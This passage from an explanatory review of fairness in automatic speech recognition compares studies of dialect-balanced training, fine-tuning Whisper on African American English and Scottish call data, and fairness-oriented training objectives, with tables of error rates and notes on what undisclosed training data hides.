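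Ulster speakers had the highest error rate with every balanced training set. Increasing the training speech from 16 to 46 hours per dialect lowered error rates for all dialects, but the gap between Ulster and Munster shrank only from 6.7 to 6.3 percentage points, and the ratio of Ulster's error rate to Munster's rose from 1.22 to 1.32.

The likely explanation is that speakers of each dialect also benefit from training on the others, but not equally. Adding 30 hours of Munster speech lowered the error rate for Connacht speakers slightly more than adding 30 hours of Connacht speech. Ulster Irish seems to be further from the other two, so its speakers gain less from the two-thirds of a balanced training set that is in the other dialects.

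Lonergan and colleagues therefore plan to give Ulster more than an equal share of the speech they collect. Adding 30 hours of Ulster speech narrowed the gap with Munster to 5.2 points, while adding 30 hours of Munster speech widened it to 10.9. The system still made more errors on Ulster speech after training on 46 hours of it than on Munster speech after training on 16 hours. The test recordings total only two and a half hours, so some of Ulster's disadvantage may come from a few speakers.

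### Why balance may not be enough

Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) offer another reason why balanced training data might not close the gaps. In *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*, they trained simple classifiers to recognise speech sounds from the encoder output of each of six models, including Whisper medium. The classifiers' training data came from either speakers in one group or a balanced mix of the same size.

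More training examples can teach a classifier to recognize a group's vowels if the encoder represents them consistently but in an unusual place. More examples help much less if the representations are widely scattered, because they then overlap with those of other sounds. Herron and colleagues found some evidence of consistent but unusual placement and more evidence of scatter. The same groups nearly always had the best results, regardless of whose speech the classifier learned from. Training only on African American speakers gave that group no advantage, and the representations of their sounds were more scattered than those of white speakers.

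Only 98 people in the data had an ethnicity label, and the software that located each sound may have been less accurate for some groups. The study also kept the encoders fixed while training the classifiers, so it cannot show whether an encoder trained on much more AAE would represent its sounds less erratically.

### Added recordings of one group

Fine-tuning on a group's own speech usually brings the largest gains. In *GC-LoRA*, Shankar, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Whisper medium on 137 hours of CORAAL and tested it on interviews from a city left out of the training set. The WER fell from 17.0% to 9.8%. Training fewer than half a million extra weights, instead of all 764 million, lowered it to 9.9%. Whisper small reached 12.3% with the same method, well below the 17.0% of the medium model without fine-tuning.

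Not all of this improvement comes from learning AAE. The same method cut errors by 67% on Switchboard telephone calls and 34% on recordings of meetings, compared with 42% on CORAAL. In each case, the model could also learn the recording conditions and the transcribers' habits. The CORAAL test used new speakers from a new place, but they came from the same collection as the training speech. Gains within one collection may not carry over to other recordings. Li and colleagues' model, for example, improved on CORAAL but failed on a documentary. Shankar and colleagues did not test their CORAAL-trained model on white speakers, so its effect on the racial gap is unknown.

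Torgbi, Clayman and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects*, did check how fine-tuning affected recognition of other speakers. They fine-tuned one copy of Whisper large-v3 on calls to an advice charity in north-east Scotland and another on calls to a housing association in the south-east, using about 47 hours of calls for each. They tested both models on both sets of calls and on people from around the British Isles reading aloud.

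| Model | WER, north-east calls | WER, south-east calls | WER, British Isles reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Whisper | 33.6% | 22.2% | 3.64% |
| Fine-tuned on north-east calls | 24.0% | 20.8% | 3.98% |
| Fine-tuned on south-east calls | 30.8% | 17.3% | 3.97% |

Each fine-tuned model made 22% to 29% fewer errors on calls to the organisation whose calls it was trained on, and 6% to 8% fewer on calls to the other. The smaller gain could come from features the two Scottish dialects share, but also from training on telephone audio or talk about housing. The models did worse on read speech, partly because of differences in transcription style, such as "whiskey" for "whisky". Some errors were real, as when one model turned "yes it is snowing in copenhagen" into "yes it is 9 in copenhagen".

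Howard University and Google have recorded a larger collection, with 600 hours of AAE from speakers in 32 states. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Howard University and Google Team Up to Improve AI Speech Recognition* reports that Google will use the recordings to improve its products. The announcements do not include error rates.

### Training objectives that aim at fairness

Developers can also change what training rewards. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of the model's mistakes, over all recordings. A method called Group DRO instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

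loss = max(L₁, L₂, …, L₂₆)

*Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* fine-tuned Whisper on the Edinburgh corpus of international English, and each L is the average loss for one of the corpus's 26 accents. The study also tested a combined objective that adds together ordinary training, Group DRO and two methods that discourage a model from relying on misleading patterns. In each cell below, the first figure is the average WER across accents, and the second is the gap between the best and worst accents in percentage points.

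| Whisper model | No fine-tuning | Ordinary | Group DRO | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 96.0 / 124.0 | 48.9 / 54.1 | 51.4 / 56.9 | 41.0 / 57.8 |
| Base | 65.5 / 103.6 | 38.7 / 47.9 | 44.3 / 43.0 | 33.7 / 59.8 |
| Small | 67.8 / 120.5 | 32.9 / 39.4 | 38.3 / 41.9 | 30.3 / 45.1 |
| Medium | 61.1 / 92.6 | 31.8 / 47.6 | 38.2 / 48.3 | 28.2 / 35.3 |
| Large | 58.3 / 114.0 | 26.7 / 30.1 | 33.3 / 37.6 | 24.1 / 30.8 |

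The combined objective had the lowest average WER at every model size, but the gap between the best and worst accents was wider than with ordinary fine-tuning in four of the five models. Group DRO, which should help the worst accent most, also widened the gap in four of five. The corpus has only 40 hours of speech, so the models may have memorised a few speakers of the hardest accents without learning the accents.

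Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, and its effect may look larger than it is. A 114-point gap is possible only if at least one accent had a WER above 100%, so the original model must have inserted many extra words. Fine-tuning may have helped largely by stopping these insertions. With Meta's SeamlessM4T, the combined objective improved recognition of almost every accent except Urdu and Indian English. The study tested the models only on the Edinburgh corpus, so it does not show whether the gains carry over to other recordings.

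*Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn’t a One-Size-Fits-All* tested this for differences between women and men. ElGhazaly and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper small on Fair-Speech and tried it on audiobooks, the Edinburgh conversations and CognoSpeak, a set of clinical interviews. For their fairness objective, they used software to make a copy of each sentence in a voice of the other sex, and trained the model to represent both versions alike. The table gives the WER for women, then men. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model.

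| Fine-tuning | Learning rate | Fair-Speech | Audiobooks | Edinburgh | CognoSpeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.1 / 15.2 | 7.3 / 7.9 | 29.1 / 31.3 | 20.1 / 21.1 |
| Ordinary | 0.00001 | 5.2 / 8.4 | 12.6 / 13.1 | 39.1 / 40.8 | 43.6 / 42.2 |
| Fairness objective, low weight | 0.00001 | 5.2 / 9.3 | 11.2 / 12.4 | 36.8 / 37.7 | 46.3 / 43.1 |
| Fairness objective, high weight | 0.0000001 | 5.6 / 10.1 | 8.2 / 9.0 | 26.3 / 29.1 | 19.3 / 20.8 |
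| Equal shares of women and men | 0.0000001 | 5.7 / 10.1 | 8.0 / 8.8 | 26.3 / 29.1 | 16.6 / 17.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning narrowed the sex gap most on Fair-Speech, from 8.2 to 3.2 points, but roughly doubled the error rate on the clinical interviews. ElGhazaly and colleagues conclude that training on balanced data carries over better to new recordings. The learning rate is a simpler explanation, because both models that failed on new recordings were trained at a rate 100 times higher than the two that did not. A fair comparison would use the same rate for all four models.

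### How a gap moves from one group to another

The group with the highest error rate can change without any group's errors rising, as when Hispanic speakers replaced Black speakers as that group with Meta's larger video model. In other cases, one group's errors rise. When Lonergan and colleagues replaced Munster speech with more Ulster and Connacht speech, Munster went from the lowest error rate to the highest. Ulster speakers did not benefit, even though training speech in their dialect rose from 11 to 16 hours.

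Such losses can happen because a model uses the same parameters for everyone. Suppose one group's "pen" sounds like another group's "pin". More recordings from the first group teach the model to write "pen" for that sound, which creates errors for the second group unless the model can use context or the rest of the voice to tell which word was meant. This mechanism is plausible, but none of these studies traced its errors to it. The explanation for Urdu and Indian English, that SeamlessM4T was originally trained on too little speech in these accents, is also a guess.

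Gaps on different axes can also move in opposite directions. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Whisper large-v3 had a lower max/min ratio than Whisper small across ethnic groups but a higher one across accents (5.3 versus 3.2). A few runaway transcripts may explain much of that rise, and the models differ in size as well as training data.

### What undisclosed training data hides

Lonergan and colleagues could explain their results partly because they knew how many hours of each dialect they used for fine-tuning. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many hours of each dialect Whisper was trained on. If it had already learned from 10,000 hours of AAE, the 137 hours from CORAAL added little new speech, and the gain probably came from learning how CORAAL's recordings sound and how its transcribers write. If it had learned from only 100 hours, the same gain could mean that AAE had been scarce.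 Researchers also cannot tell whether any group of English speakers in Whisper's data is like Ulster speakers, for whom equal hours were not enough.

Secrecy about training data also makes test results harder to interpret. Torgbi and colleagues point out that OpenAI may have trained Whisper on the public British recordings they used for comparison, which would inflate its accuracy on them. Similarly, if Google's products improve for AAE speakers after it uses the Howard recordings, outsiders will be able to measure the improvement, but not how much of it came from the new speech, unless Google publishes a comparison with a model trained without it.
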